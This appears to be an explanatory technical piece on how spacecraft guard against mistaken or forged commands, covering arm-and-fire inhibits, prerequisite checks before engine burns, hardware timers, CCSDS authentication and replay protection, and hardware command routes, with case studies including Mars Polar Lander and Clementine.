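Two commands sent from the same mistaken plan are arguably one error. An operator who has the wrong valve in mind will arm it and then open it. The second command helps only if the decision to send it uses new information, such as fresh telemetry, another person's judgement or an onboard sensor reading. On WIRE, the arm and fire commands went out about a second apart, which left no time to study the telemetry between them.

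The Aerospace Corporation's *Remote Access*, which gives guidance on privileged spacecraft operations, suggests holding points timed to match a spacecraft's contacts with the ground, so that operators confirm the effect of one step before they allow the next. It permits essential recovery actions without this wait, since a spacecraft in trouble may not survive until the next contact.

Waiting while the system is armed creates a different danger. Pausing before arming is safer, as is separating permission from power, as in the pyrovalve example. The Aerospace Corporation's *Malicious Use of hardware commands* gives rules for risky maintenance functions that would also suit an armed system. The spacecraft enables these functions only for a limited time and in certain operating modes, disables them after a timeout or a reset, and shows their state in telemetry. Disabling them after a reset matters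 because a computer that restarted in the armed state could act on a single command, even though no operator had armed it since the restart.

A timeout can also fail, as happened on the spacecraft with the defective countdown timer. A second timer in separate hardware is a better backup than another timer in the same software. HESSI had such a hardware limit on its torque rods, electromagnets that turn the satellite. When operators commanded the rods manually, the power electronics cut off the current after 2.5 seconds.

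A short timeout may also expire before the execute command for a needed action arrives. If the limit is 10 seconds and a busy ground station delays the execute command by 12 seconds, the spacecraft rejects a correct command. Designers can reduce this risk by basing the timeout on the longest expected delays and by letting operators start again from the arm command. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of timing out, the chance that two attempts both time out is 0.04%.

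Staying armed for longer can be less risky than waiting to arm until an emergency, when there may be no time for a second attempt. The Shuttle's safe-and-arm device was armed about five minutes before the boosters ignited. If the officer had needed to arm it during an emergency, a jammed mechanism could have left a stray booster flying.

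## What does the spacecraft check before it obeys?

The onboard software's prerequisite checks are meant to establish that the spacecraft is ready for an action, because separate arm and execute commands show only that somebody asked for it twice.

NASA's general list of conditions requires the spacecraft to be in the correct mode and configuration, the components the command needs to be available, and the command to arrive in the proper sequence. The command's parameters must be correct as well as in range, a distinction that mattered for Voyager 2.

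When the software rejects a command, it should also report the reason. Otherwise, operators may send the command again. If they know that a tank's pressure is too low, for example, they can look for a leak.

The checks must also meet the rule in NASA's *Safety-Critical Software Design Requirements* that no single software event may start a hazard. A check breaks this rule if one corrupted value can both pass the check and trigger the action.

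NASA's *Computer-Based Control System Safety Requirements* (1995) sets minimum requirements for computers that control the International Space Station's systems. It covers the flight computers and the facilities where engineers develop and maintain their software. Those facilities matter because a check is reliable only if engineers load the right limits into it. NASA's software requirements also call for tests of any loaded data, rules and scripts that affect hazardous behaviour.

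### Checks before an engine burn

Consider an imaginary spacecraft with a mass of 1,000 kilograms, including 100 kilograms of propellant. Its engine uses 0.125 kilograms of propellant a second and expels it at 3,200 metres per second. A burn of 240 seconds therefore uses 30 kilograms and changes the spacecraft's speed by

Δ*v* = 3,200 × ln(1,000 / 970) ≈ 97 metres per second

The table shows checks that the software might make before ignition, with invented limits.

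| Check | Condition for ignition | Example of an error it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Engine within 1 degree of the planned direction, and almost no rotation | The spacecraft did not finish turning |
| Tank pressure | Between 15 and 18 bar | Pressurizing gas has leaked away |
| Valve state | Isolation valve open, engine valve closed | An earlier command did not work |
| Burn duration | Matches the planned change in speed, and is no more than 250 seconds | Somebody entered the wrong number |
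| Time of ignition | Within 5 seconds of the planned time | Operators loaded last week's script |
| Remaining propellant | At least 40 kilograms, including a reserve of 10 | An earlier burn used more than expected |

The limits depend on how much harm an error would do. If the engine points 1 degree off, about 1.7 metres per second of the change in speed goes sideways, putting the spacecraft roughly 150 kilometres off course after a day. If it points the opposite way, the burn slows the spacecraft instead of speeding it up. Timing matters most close to a planet. A spacecraft in low Earth orbit travels about 7.6 kilometres a second, so a burn that starts one minute late starts more than 450 kilometres from the planned position.

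The duration needs two tests because a range check catches only large errors. Changing one bit can turn 240 seconds into 496, which is over the limit, but changing a different bit gives 176, which is within it. The software can catch the second error if the command also states the intended change in speed. It calculates the duration needed for that change and rejects the command if the two durations disagree. This second test would not help if the operators had planned the wrong manoeuvre.

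### Checks during the burn

A burn can go wrong after passing every check at ignition, so the software has to keep checking. If the spacecraft starts to rotate or turns too far from its planned direction, the software can close the engine valve. It can also compare the measured acceleration with the expected value of about 0.4 metres per second squared. Low acceleration may mean that the engine is running badly or that a valve is only partly open.

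These limits must allow for the vibration and uneven thrust of a normal engine start. Designers can require a reading to stay outside its limit for, say, half a second before the software reacts. A longer wait causes fewer needless shutdowns but gives a real fault more time to do damage.

A normal burn ends when the accelerometers show that the spacecraft has gained 97 metres per second. If they read too low, a software timer can end the burn at 250 seconds. If the computer freezes, neither method will work, so a separate hardware timer should cut power to the engine valve at, say, 260 seconds, and the valve should close when it loses power. Burning for 20 seconds longer than normal would use an extra 2.5 kilograms of propellant and add about 8 metres per second, which the spacecraft could probably correct. Without a hardware timer, a frozen computer could leave the engine running until the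 tanks were empty, more than 13 minutes after ignition.

The hardware timer needs its own clock and its own switch in the valve's power supply. The flight computer must not be able to extend the limit during the burn, because a program stuck in a loop might keep restarting the timer.

NASA Goddard's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2009) also requires live telemetry and the ability to send commands for a spacecraft's first thruster firings. A wiring or software error may make the thrusters push the wrong way, so that the spacecraft spins faster when it tries to slow down. If the spacecraft has other means of turning, such as reaction wheels, the first firings must be small enough for those to stop the spin. NASA Goddard adds that the onboard system should shut down a faulty firing before the spacecraft loses too much power or becomes too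 hot or cold to recover.

Stopping a burn can also go wrong. *The NEAR Rendezvous* describes an aborted burn on NEAR, a NASA asteroid mission. A command was missing from the onboard script for handling an abort, and the spacecraft lost its proper orientation. According to *Crash and Burn*, an article on software failures, two different versions of the software had the same version number, and the spacecraft carried the one without the correct script. Engineers therefore need to test the response to a failed check as carefully as the check itself. For some burns, such as one to enter orbit around a planet, stopping may also be more dangerous than continuing.

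### Whether the data can be trusted

A check is unreliable if its data comes from the unit the command is about to switch. Suppose the software powers the firing electronics only if they report being disarmed. They can't report anything meaningful while they are off, and while starting up they may report "disarmed" and fire anyway. On the WIRE spacecraft, one chip controlled both arming and firing, so a fault in that chip could have made its own status report worthless. A sensor on the wire to the charges, with separate power and electronics, would have been a better source.

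ECSS calls the conditions under which a reading is meaningful the reading's "validity". Its example is a gyroscope, whose output is random when the power is off. Software that checks the spacecraft's rotation therefore has to confirm that the gyroscope is on before using its reading, because a random value could fall within the limits.

ECSS also lists three ways for onboard software to monitor a reading, which catch different faults. Limit-checking tests whether a reading is within a set range, such as 15 to 18 bar for tank pressure. Expected-value-checking tests whether a reading matches a set value, for example whether a valve reports "open" when it should. Delta-checking measures how much a reading has changed, so it can reveal a leak while the pressure is still within limits. A sensor stuck at 16 bar would pass a limit check indefinitely, so comparing it with a second sensor helps.

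Even a correct reading can be out of date by the time the software acts on it. If the software checks the tank pressure a minute before ignition, a leak can start in that minute, or another stored command can close a valve. Designers can shorten the gap by repeating the checks immediately before ignition. They can also block other commands from changing the valves, the attitude or the operating mode until the burn ends.

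The same problem arises when operators pause an action and resume it later. Under NASA's guidance, software may resume a blocked operation only after somebody has lifted the block and the software has verified all the prerequisite checks. The spacecraft might have turned or lost pressure during the pause, which would make the earlier results out of date.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in December 1999 because its software acted on an old reading. *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, a report by a Jet Propulsion Laboratory review board, found that the software probably shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

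The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander could tip over. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect the ground, and the software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. Two consecutive "touchdown" readings from any one leg were enough to stop the engines.

To prevent an early shutdown, the software was not supposed to use the sensors until the radar measured an altitude of 40 metres. At that point, if a sensor had just given two "touchdown" readings in a row, the software marked it as failed and ignored it, since the lander was still in the air.

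However, the software had been reading the sensors since before the lander entered the atmosphere, because engineers wanted to keep the processor's workload constant. When the legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, the movement could make a sensor briefly signal touchdown. If the signal lasted for two readings, the software recorded a touchdown and never cleared the record.

About a minute later, at 40 metres, the sensor was working normally and passed its test. The software was now allowed to act on the touchdown signal it had stored, so it stopped the engines. The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour).

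A false signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could not produce two consecutive readings, while one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. Between those lengths, the result depended on when the signal began, and a 16-millisecond signal starting at a random time had about a 60% chance of producing two readings. After the loss, engineers twice unfolded the legs of a similar lander at Martian temperatures. The false signals lasted from 7.3 to 26.5 milliseconds, and in each test at least one leg produced a signal longer than 20 milliseconds.

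This makes an early shutdown likely but does not prove it. The lander sent no telemetry during its descent, and the board's conclusion assumes the lander was still working when the engines started. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* lists other failures the board considered plausible, including loss of control and surface conditions the lander was not designed to survive.

The sensor test at 40 metres checked for a sensor that was stuck on. Engineers had simulated that fault, and the software handled it correctly. But the test checked only the latest readings, not the stored result, so it missed a sensor that had given a false signal and then recovered.

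The engineers working on the next lander, planned for 2001, corrected the fault with one line of code, which cleared the stored result before the software evaluated each new pair of readings. This was better than marking any leg with a stored touchdown as failed, because the software would then have ignored working sensors. If all three legs had given false signals as they unfolded, the lander would have had no way to detect the ground.

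Requiring signals from two legs would not have been reliable either. JPL found that signals from two legs would have triggered a shutdown in the second of the later tests. On sloping ground, waiting for the second signal could also have taken longer than 50 milliseconds.

Engineers had several chances to find the fault before launch. The requirements for the whole lander prohibited any use of the sensor data above a set altitude, but engineers left this rule out of the software requirements, so nobody tested whether the software followed it. A leg test in June 1997 revealed the false signals, but reviewers did not consider them when they went through the touchdown code two weeks later. The engineer responsible for the sensors was not at that review.

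In June 1998, a test unfolded Mars Polar Lander's legs with the touchdown software running, but the touchdown sensors were miswired because of a mistake in a drawing. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to show that the sensors worked, but they did not unfold the legs again. JPL says that repeating the test might have revealed the software fault. An engineer discovered it after the spacecraft was lost, while testing the 2001 lander. He pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early, released it, and was surprised to see the engines shut down before landing.

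### Clementine

Clementine, a joint mission of NASA and the US Department of Defense, mapped the Moon in 1994 and then left for an asteroid. On 7 May, according to NASA, a computer problem made a thruster fire for about 11 minutes, until the propellant ran out. This left the spacecraft spinning at about 80 revolutions per minute with no way to stop. Controllers had to cancel the asteroid flyby.

Accounts of Clementine's loss differ on the details. *Crash and Burn* attributes it to a sequencing error that opened the valves of four of the spacecraft's 12 thrusters. SEGGER's *Using a watchdog in a multi-task (RTOS) environment* (2017), a software company's blog post, attributes it to the lack of a few lines of watchdog code. NASA's 1997 account of a spacecraft with a defective countdown timer probably also describes Clementine, since Clementine's mission ended when the thrusters kept firing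 and the project had never built its planned watchdog timer.

If so, the software timer failed to end the firing. It measured how long the thrusters had been on, but nothing checked whether the timer itself was working. A prerequisite check would not have helped if the firing began normally, or if the software opened the valves without a command.

A hardware timer on the thruster valves would very probably have saved the propellant. If it had closed them after 10 seconds, the thrusters would have used about 1.5% of what they consumed in the 11-minute firing, assuming a steady flow.

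A watchdog timer that only restarts the computer is less certain to help. Working software resets the timer regularly. If the software freezes, the timer runs out and restarts the computer, but the valves may stay open during the restart unless the hardware closes them. NASA now requires software to return to a known safe state whenever it restarts, which for a thruster would normally mean closed valves.

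A review by the National Academies found that Clementine's 22-month development schedule had left too little time to write and fully test the flight software. Sorensen and Spudis report in *The Clementine mission* that, while the spacecraft was at the Moon, operators ran every command sequence on a ground test system before sending it. This can catch mistakes in a script, but it may miss a flight software fault that appears only under conditions the test does not reproduce.

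### When a check blocks a good command

Each added check, like an added switch in series, makes it more likely that a good command fails. Suppose each of the six checks before the burn has an independent 0.5% chance of failing because of a bad reading when the spacecraft is ready. The chance that at least one blocks the burn is 1 − 0.995⁶, or about 3%.

Using three sensors for each check and accepting the majority reading would reduce this to about 0.04%, if the sensors fail independently. Majority voting adds weight and cost, though, and it doesn't help if all three sensors share a fault or if the limit is wrong.

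The software should also report all failed conditions together. If it reports only the first, operators 20 light-minutes away may correct one problem, wait 40 minutes for a reply, and learn of another.

Operators may need to override a check that is clearly wrong. For example, one pressure sensor may have failed while two others, and the engine's performance in the previous burn, show that the tank is fine. NASA requires an operator to take at least two independent actions to override a software function. Under its guidance, the actions should use different kinds of input, such as a touchscreen and a physical button, or different software contexts, such as separate windows. Clicking "OK" twice in the same window would not count as two independent actions.

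Requiring two independent actions to override a rejected command prevents accidental overrides but not mistaken ones, because one operator can perform both actions. NASA's requirement does not call for a second person. Overriding the rejection of a hazardous command would be safer if someone who did not prepare the command had to review the data behind the rejection before approving the override. On a crewed spacecraft far from Earth, that person may have to be another crew member.

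Clementine's team divided authority over changes to its plans at the Moon in a similar way. According to Sorensen and Spudis, the mission manager could approve most requests, but those that posed a significant risk to the mission went to the director of operations. The same division would suit overrides, with a senior person deciding on any that could end the mission.

The program that requested an action should not be able to override its rejection, because the fault that produced a bad request could also produce the override. For the same reason, a stored sequence should not contain overrides for its own commands. If operators know in advance that a check will wrongly reject a command, they can correct the check's limit and test the new value before they load the sequence.

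An override should also be narrow. If the pressure sensor has failed, operators need to bypass the pressure check for one burn, while the checks on attitude, valves and duration stay on. The bypass should expire after that burn so that it does not hide a real leak before the next burn. The hardware timer should also stay active, because a faulty pressure sensor does not make a longer burn safe.

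## How does a spacecraft know that a command is genuine?

A command from a stranger could pass every prerequisite check, because those checks test the spacecraft's state, not the sender's identity. Engineers therefore also need error detection to show whether the bits arrived as sent, authentication to show whether the sender is who it claims to be, and authorisation to determine whether that sender may give this particular command.

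Error detection does not stop forgery. The ground sends commands in frames, each of which can carry a two-byte check on its entire contents in addition to the check bits on each 56-bit block. A randomly scrambled frame has about a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing the two-byte check. But the formula is public and uses no secret, so a forger can compute the right value as easily as the operators can.

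A label isn't proof either. ECSS requires every telecommand packet to state its source, but whoever builds the packet fills in that field.

### From shared key to authentication code

CCSDS published a standard for securing these frames in 2015, and its *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2024) explains how the standard works and the reasoning behind it. Before launch, engineers load the same secret key into the spacecraft and the control centre. They also agree on a "security association", a set of settings that includes the algorithm, the key and the current sequence number. Computers on the internet often negotiate such settings at the start of a session. CCSDS considered this too complex for spacecraft, whose contacts with the ground may be short or delayed by distance.

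Sending a command then takes five steps:

1. The control centre adds one to its sequence number. It writes the new number into the frame, with an index that identifies the security association.
2. It feeds the index, the number, the command and the secret key into the algorithm, which produces an authentication code. The control centre attaches this code to the frame.
3. The spacecraft checks the frame for transmission errors and discards it if it is damaged.
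4. The spacecraft computes its own code from the received frame and its copy of the key. If anyone has changed even one bit of the protected data, the two codes will almost certainly differ.
5. The spacecraft compares the sequence number with the last one it accepted. It carries out the command only if both the code and the number are valid.

The authentication code would also detect noise, but CCSDS puts step 3 before the authentication check so that operators can tell a poor radio link from an attempted forgery.

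Encryption hides a command's contents from eavesdroppers, but without authentication it doesn't protect against someone substituting other data, and CCSDS warns that it can give a false sense of security. IAASS gives the option of encrypting a satellite's radio link in place of an inhibit, which is therefore much safer if the link also authenticates each command.

Authentication cannot guarantee that a command arrives. The CCSDS standard does not cover jamming, and it leaves the frames that control retransmission unprotected. An attacker could use those frames to interrupt commanding for a while, but CCSDS accepts this risk because the legitimate operator can reset the retransmission system afterwards.

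### A replayed fire command

An exact copy of a genuine frame has a valid authentication code, so the code alone can't stop someone from recording a command and sending it again. The sequence number deals with this. CCSDS's *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (2021), a draft revision of the standard, has the spacecraft accept only numbers higher than the last one it accepted. It also sets a "window", the largest permitted difference between the received number and the expected one, to allow for frames lost on the way.

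Suppose operators fire a spacecraft's engine with frame 4,213, and somebody records the transmission. The next day, the last frame number the spacecraft has accepted is 4,260, and its window is 100.

| Frame that arrives | Number | Code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operators' next command | 4,261 | Valid | Accepted |
| The recorded fire command | 4,213 | Valid | Rejected, because the number is too low |
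| The recorded fire command with a new number | 4,261 | Invalid | Rejected, because the code was computed for 4,213 |
| A genuine command after 20 lost frames | 4,281 | Valid | Accepted |
| A genuine command after a counter error on the ground | 4,900 | Valid | Rejected, because the number is outside the window |

To give the recorded command an acceptable number, the forger would need the key to compute a new code.

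A sequence number shows the order of commands but not their age. If a fire command is delayed by an hour and nothing with a higher number arrives first, the spacecraft will still accept it. A short armed period protects against this, because the engine will have returned to its safe state before the delayed command arrives. An expiry time inside the authenticated command would also work.

### Changing keys in flight

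Operators replace keys periodically, and CCSDS supports three ways to supply new ones. In one, engineers load every key before launch, so no key crosses the radio link, but the supply may run out. With a new key each month, 120 keys last ten years, and a spacecraft that survives for 15 years needs 60 more.

Alternatively, engineers can load a few master keys before launch, and operators can later send new working keys encrypted under a master key, which is called over-the-air rekeying (OTAR). ESA's *Protect OTAR Key Management Service* (2022) calls for a security protocol to protect all rekeying messages. In the remaining method, operators send a number that need not be secret, and the spacecraft combines it with a master key to generate the working key. Both methods can supply keys indefinitely, but they make the master keys extremely valuable to a thief.

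Once a new key is active on board, operators can switch to it from one frame to the next by changing the index in the frame. It makes sense to keep the old key until the spacecraft has accepted a command under the new one.

### Who may send which command

A valid code shows that a frame came from somebody with access to the key, but not which operator sent the command or whether that person had permission. CCSDS considers access control relevant to telecommands but left it out of the standard, describing the remaining risk as mitigated.

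Projects therefore have to handle authorisation elsewhere. The control centre's software can restrict hazardous commands to certain operators. A project can also use the standard to divide authority by giving separate command channels separate keys. For example, a university team could hold a key that works only on the channel to its camera. The authentication code covers the channel's identifier, so redirecting a camera frame to the propulsion channel would invalidate the code. The onboard software still has to ensure that the camera channel accepts only camera commands.

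### What Europe requires and what missions do

The 2025 ECSS operability standard requires a level of security "commensurate with the mission needs", but it does not require authentication. An explanatory note lists authentication and authorisation of each telecommand among the measures that security "can" include, and under ECSS's drafting rules "can" is purely descriptive. Another note recommends the CCSDS security standard's basic mode for authenticating telecommands, along with the procedures for managing keys.

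A European project could therefore comply without authenticating any commands if it judged that its mission didn't need authentication. The rules on damaged commands are stricter. ECSS requires the spacecraft to reject invalid telecommands, such as those with a wrong length, a failed error check or an invalid destination, rather than pass them on. A European draft adaptation of CCSDS's *TC Space Data Link Protocol* (2020) also deletes the clause that made the two-byte check optional.

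According to *scsp URI and SCSP* (2026), a proposal for a new command protocol, established defence and agency missions use the CCSDS security standard, but many older, commercial and small-satellite missions send commands with neither encryption nor authentication. The proposal gives no figures, so it supports only this rough division. The new protocol would add digital signatures and rules about who may send which commands, both of which the CCSDS link standard lacks.

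The age of the standard probably explains part of the gap. CCSDS added its procedures for managing keys only in 2020, and satellites designed before then may keep working for many years. Another reason, according to *Developing a CCSDS compliant platform*, is that some commercial operators wrongly relied on keeping their command formats secret. A secret format is a poor substitute for a key, because operators can replace a stolen key much more easily than redesign a satellite's command system.

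### Terra and Landsat 7

Unknown parties interfered with two American Earth observation satellites in 2007 and 2008. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2011), which advises Congress, used an Air Force briefing to describe four events.

| Date | Satellite | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2007 | Landsat 7 | At least 12 minutes | Nobody noticed until after the July 2008 event |
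| 20 June 2008 | Terra | At least 2 minutes | The intruder completed every step needed to command the satellite but issued no commands |
| 23 July 2008 | Landsat 7 | At least 12 minutes | The intruder did not complete every step |
| 22 October 2008 | Terra | At least 9 minutes | As in June |

NASA confirmed two suspicious events involving Terra. In a statement quoted in Redmond Magazine's *China Asserts No Involvement in US Satellite Hacks* (2011), it said there had been "no commands successfully sent to the satellite".

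It is unclear who was responsible. The commission noted that the techniques seemed consistent with Chinese military writings, but it had no specific evidence of who was behind them, and China denied involvement. General Robert Kehler, the head of US Strategic Command, called what he had seen "inconclusive", according to Design World's *U.S. commander cannot pin down satellite anomaly* (2011). Grego (2011), in *Hacked Satellites?*, found very little evidence that the Chinese military was responsible. She also questioned the motive, since much of Landsat's data is free and China had operated a ground station to collect it.

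The commission described the events as apparently consistent with cyber activity against the satellites' command and control systems. It didn't report whether either satellite authenticated its commands, so it's unclear whether authentication would have stopped the intruder. That would depend heavily on how the intruder got in. Authentication on the radio link stops an outsider with a transmitter and no key, but if an intruder takes over the control centre's computers, those computers may attach a valid code to the intruder's commands.

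The first event also shows why detection matters, since nobody noticed it for nine months. The CCSDS standard lets a spacecraft report failed security checks in its telemetry, which can alert operators to a forged command even if the command did no harm.

### A genuine mistake

Authentication does not stop an authorised sender from sending a mistaken command. The outdated pointing command that cut off contact with Voyager 2 would have passed every test in the security standard, because the control centre would have computed a valid code for whichever version it sent.

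A project could require different keys for the arm and fire commands and give them to different people, so that no one person could send both. That would help against a stolen key or a careless operator, but both people could still make the same mistake. Physical inhibits, such as the one NASA's 1980 Shuttle rules required to block radio commands, are therefore still useful.

### Locking out the owner

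The tests that reject forged commands also reject genuine ones sent with the wrong key or sequence number. In the earlier example, the spacecraft had last accepted frame 4,260. Suppose the control centre's computer fails, and operators restore a backup whose counter stands at 4,200. The spacecraft rejects their next 60 frames as replays and accepts the 61st, so this error corrects itself.

If operators send 150 frames while the spacecraft's receiver is off, their next frame, number 4,411, is 150 above the expected number. That is outside the window of 100, so the spacecraft rejects the frame, and each further attempt widens the gap.

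If telemetry reports the last sequence number the spacecraft accepted, operators can set their counter back. This is risky with algorithms that use the sequence number as a starting value that must never repeat with the same key. CCSDS warns that mishandling such values can make the protection useless. Operators can avoid the repetition by switching to a spare security association, which has its own key and counter.

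If an ordinary frame is lost and an urgent one with a higher number gets through, the spacecraft will reject the ordinary frame as a replay when the ground resends it. CCSDS generally advises against mixing the two kinds of frame on one secured channel while ordinary frames are awaiting acceptance.

Keys can also fail if radiation corrupts the spacecraft's copy, or if operators activate the wrong key and lose the ability to correct their mistake. A command that changes a key may therefore deserve as much protection as one that fires an engine. ECSS's ban on any telecommand that permanently ends commanding also applies to key changes, so the design needs a way to restore commanding.

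One way to restore commanding is a "clear mode", in which the spacecraft accepts commands without authentication. CCSDS recommends against this on security grounds but acknowledges that projects often ask for it. It may be justified on a civilian mission that is more likely to lose its spacecraft through a broken command link than through a forged command. Either a ground command or the spacecraft's fault protection can activate clear mode. ECSS requires the spacecraft to begin a recovery if it has received no telecommand for a set period, and notes that the recovery can include clearing the authentication.

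If that period is too short, a routine outage at a ground station removes the protection. If it is too long, a spacecraft with another fault may run out of power before its owner can reach it. Jamming could also cause the silence, and the spacecraft would then drop its protection while somebody was interfering with it.

CCSDS describes a safer alternative, a recovery association that operators use only as a last resort. Its settings are stored apart from those of other associations, and its onboard keys should be impossible to erase, reload or revoke. Operators can then regain control without letting everyone else command the spacecraft. The drawback is that a stolen key can't be revoked and compromises the spacecraft for the rest of its life, so the ground copy needs very careful storage.

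CCSDS considers it unreasonable for a spacecraft to limit wrong authentication codes the way many websites limit wrong passwords, because a forger could use up the allowed attempts and lock out the owner. It prefers a code long enough to resist guessing. At a thousand guesses a second, trying every 32-bit code would take about 50 days, while trying every 64-bit code would take nearly 600 million years. The algorithm it recommends normally uses 128 bits.

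None of these measures helps if commands to the security unit have to pass through a main computer that has stopped working. CCSDS therefore suggests that operators should be able to control the unit without that computer.

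## Why do some commands bypass the flight software?

If a spacecraft's main computer freezes, it cannot carry out a restart command, even one that is error-free and has a valid authentication code. Engineers therefore route a few commands to electronics that carry them out without the flight software.

ECSS requires all onboard equipment to be commandable in every anticipated emergency. It notes that this implies a need for essential telecommands, which can restore command processing after a processor fails. The more specific term "high priority command" refers to an electrical pulse that a command pulse distribution unit sends directly to hardware.

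A watchdog timer can often restart a frozen computer without help from the ground. But the timer may have failed, operators may have disabled it, or a program stuck in a loop may keep resetting it.

### From the decoder to the relay

Designs differ in detail, but a hardware command to switch on a backup computer typically works like this:

1. A radio receiver passes the bits to the command decoder, which checks them for errors.
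2. The decoder reads the address in the command. Most addresses lead to the onboard computer, but designers reserve one for hardware commands.
3. If the command carries the reserved address, the decoder passes its contents to the pulse distribution unit, which has a separate wire to each relay it controls.
4. The unit reads which wire to use and how long the pulse should last. One byte is enough to choose among 256 wires.
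5. The unit sends a pulse of current down that wire, usually for a fraction of a second.
6. The pulse moves a latching relay, a switch that keeps its new position after the current stops. The relay connects the backup computer to the power supply.

The relay needs no power or further commands to stay in position. The time limit on the pulse keeps the relay's coil from overheating.

Dynex's datasheet *MA28140 Packet Telecommand Decoder* (2001) describes a single radiation-resistant chip containing the decoder, an authentication unit and the core logic of the pulse distribution unit. With such a chip, a spacecraft can check that a hardware command is genuine even when its computer has stopped. According to TU Delft, the high priority route typically uses only analogue components, which are less prone to radiation effects. The Dynex chip is digital, so some designs evidently rely on radiation-resistant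 manufacturing instead.

### What hardware commands control

Hardware commands usually control a limited set of critical functions. TU Delft's examples are switching a subsystem on or off and restoring its default settings. The first column of the table lists ECSS's examples of essential telecommands. The other columns show why each might need a hardware route and what a mistaken command could do.

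| Function | Why the software may be unable to do it | Possible effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Processor on or off | A processor without power cannot switch itself on | The flight software stops |
| Processor reset | A frozen program may never read the command | The restart interrupts an engine burn |
| Watchdog on or off | A faulty watchdog may restart the computer before it can read the command | A later freeze lasts until operators notice |
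| Reconfiguration module on or off (electronics that switch to backup equipment) | A faulty module may keep switching between computers | The spacecraft does not replace a failed computer by itself |
| Transmitter on or off | The computer may have stopped while the transmitter was off | Operators lose the signal |

A restart helps only if the computer then loads working software. ECSS therefore requires enough memory for at least two complete copies of the software for each processor module, and a single command that selects which copy to load at the next reset. If the frozen computer has to carry out that command, operators can't switch to the other copy. ECSS also requires access to the stored copies whichever processor is in use, so operators can switch on the backup processor and make repairs from there.

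### Routes that share no common point

Every command passes through a decoder, even those that bypass the computer. If a spacecraft had only one decoder, a single fault could block all commands. ECSS requires redundant, independent hardware for all essential telecommands, which it says implies at least two decoders. The command for a given action must be the same on either route, so operators do not need a different version in an emergency.

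ECSS also requires at least two active receivers at all times, connected to different antennas. A spacecraft that has lost control of its orientation may have one antenna pointing away from Earth. The receivers must be cross-strapped to the decoders, meaning either receiver can feed either decoder.

Suppose each receiver and each decoder has an independent 1% chance of failing during a mission. In two separate chains, each with one receiver and one decoder, a chain fails with probability 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, and both chains fail in about 4 missions in 10,000. With cross-strapping, which connects each receiver to both decoders, the spacecraft loses commanding only if both receivers or both decoders fail, or in about 2 missions in 10,000. The extra connections can also spread a fault, so designers must ensure that a short circuit in one decoder cannot disable both receivers.

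The rule against shared nodes and paths is hard to meet for mission-critical commands, because two decoders that drive the same relay still have that relay in common. Adding a second relay in parallel removes the shared node but creates another way for the action to happen by accident.

Two identical decoders may also share a design fault. ECSS partly addresses this by requiring that operators be able to carry out critical telecommands in different ways. For example, an onboard schedule might carry out a command that operators normally send through the pulse distribution unit. A hardware route and a software route share fewer faults than two copies of the same chip.

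Operators also need to know whether a hardware command worked. ECSS does not require an acceptance report for commands that hardware alone executes, so operators have to look for the effect in telemetry. Because telemetry normally comes from the computer, ECSS also requires high priority telemetry, which is typically generated by hardware and must be available whenever a transmitter is active, even if the application software is not running. *Advanced Uplink and Downlink Processing Solutions*, a product description from the Southwest Research Institute in the United States, describes a unit that decodes critical commands in hardware and also collects data on the spacecraft's health and prepares them for transmission.

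### Limiting a route without software checks

A hardware command does not depend on the flight software, so it works when the software has failed but also bypasses the software's prerequisite checks. If operators reset the computer with a hardware command during an engine burn, nothing in its path checks whether the engine is running.

The simplest way to limit the danger is to keep the number of commands that bypass the flight software small. ECSS requires that the ground be able to command every onboard device individually, but ordinary commands over the data bus can do this, so most devices need no hardware route. Designers can also leave out the most dangerous options. For mission-critical power controls, ECSS requires a function that switches to the backup path and forbids one that switches the power off, so a mistaken command changes which equipment is running without leaving the spacecraft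 unpowered.

For the dangerous commands that remain, designers can use hardware arming. One pulse closes an arm relay in the path of the firing current, and a second pulse on a different wire closes a fire relay in the same path. A latching arm relay stays closed until another pulse opens it, even if the spacecraft loses power or contact with Earth. To keep the armed period short, designers need either a separate hardware timer that opens the relay or a relay that opens when its coil current stops.

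Wiring can also enforce simple conditions without software. For example, a switch that closes only when the spacecraft separates from its rocket can keep power from the transmitter until then. Checking something like the planned length of a burn this way would take far more electronics.

The numbers that select the wires also need protection. Suppose output 6 (00000110 in binary) resets the processor and output 7 (00000111) switches off the transmitter. If a charged particle flips the last bit after the decoder has checked the command, the spacecraft carries out the wrong command. Designers can prevent this by using only numbers with an even number of ones, because flipping any single bit then produces an unused number. This leaves 128 of the 256 numbers, enough for a small set of commands.

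Operators often repeat hardware commands because they may have no telemetry to show whether the first one arrived. ECSS requires that repeating a telecommand never cause permanent damage or loss of a function. A second "on" pulse does nothing to a latching relay that is already on. But a computer that takes 60 seconds to start will never finish if operators reset it every 30 seconds.

### Can a hardware command fire an explosive charge?

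The European standard, ECSS, appears to allow pyrotechnic commands to bypass the flight software. Its examples of essential telecommands neither include nor exclude pyrotechnics. Elsewhere, it cites pyrotechnic commands as an example of commands that need two separate actions, and it describes a critical telecommand that the ground normally sends through a pulse distribution unit. A designer could therefore send the arm command, the fire command or both by the hardware route.

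The table compares the choices, assuming that the software cannot send hardware commands itself.

| Arm command | Fire command | Can faulty software fire the charge? | Can operators fire it if the computer stops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Yes | No |
| Hardware | Software | Only after operators arm it | No |
| Software | Hardware | No | Only if it is already armed |
| Hardware | Hardware | No | Yes |

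For a charge that can wait until the computer is working again, the second arrangement seems best because it prevents faulty software from arming the circuit but still lets working software check the spacecraft's state immediately before firing. For a charge that releases the solar panels, two hardware commands may be safer, because the spacecraft could run out of power while operators try to repair the computer. However, no software check would then prevent an operator from firing the charge by mistake.

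The table's assumption conflicts with another European rule. Operators can load and start stored programs called onboard control procedures, and ECSS requires that these procedures be able to send any command that the ground can send. Read literally, this rule includes hardware commands, so one faulty procedure could both arm and fire the charge. A project that wants to prevent software from operating an arm relay would have to tailor the rule.

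### The recovery of SOHO

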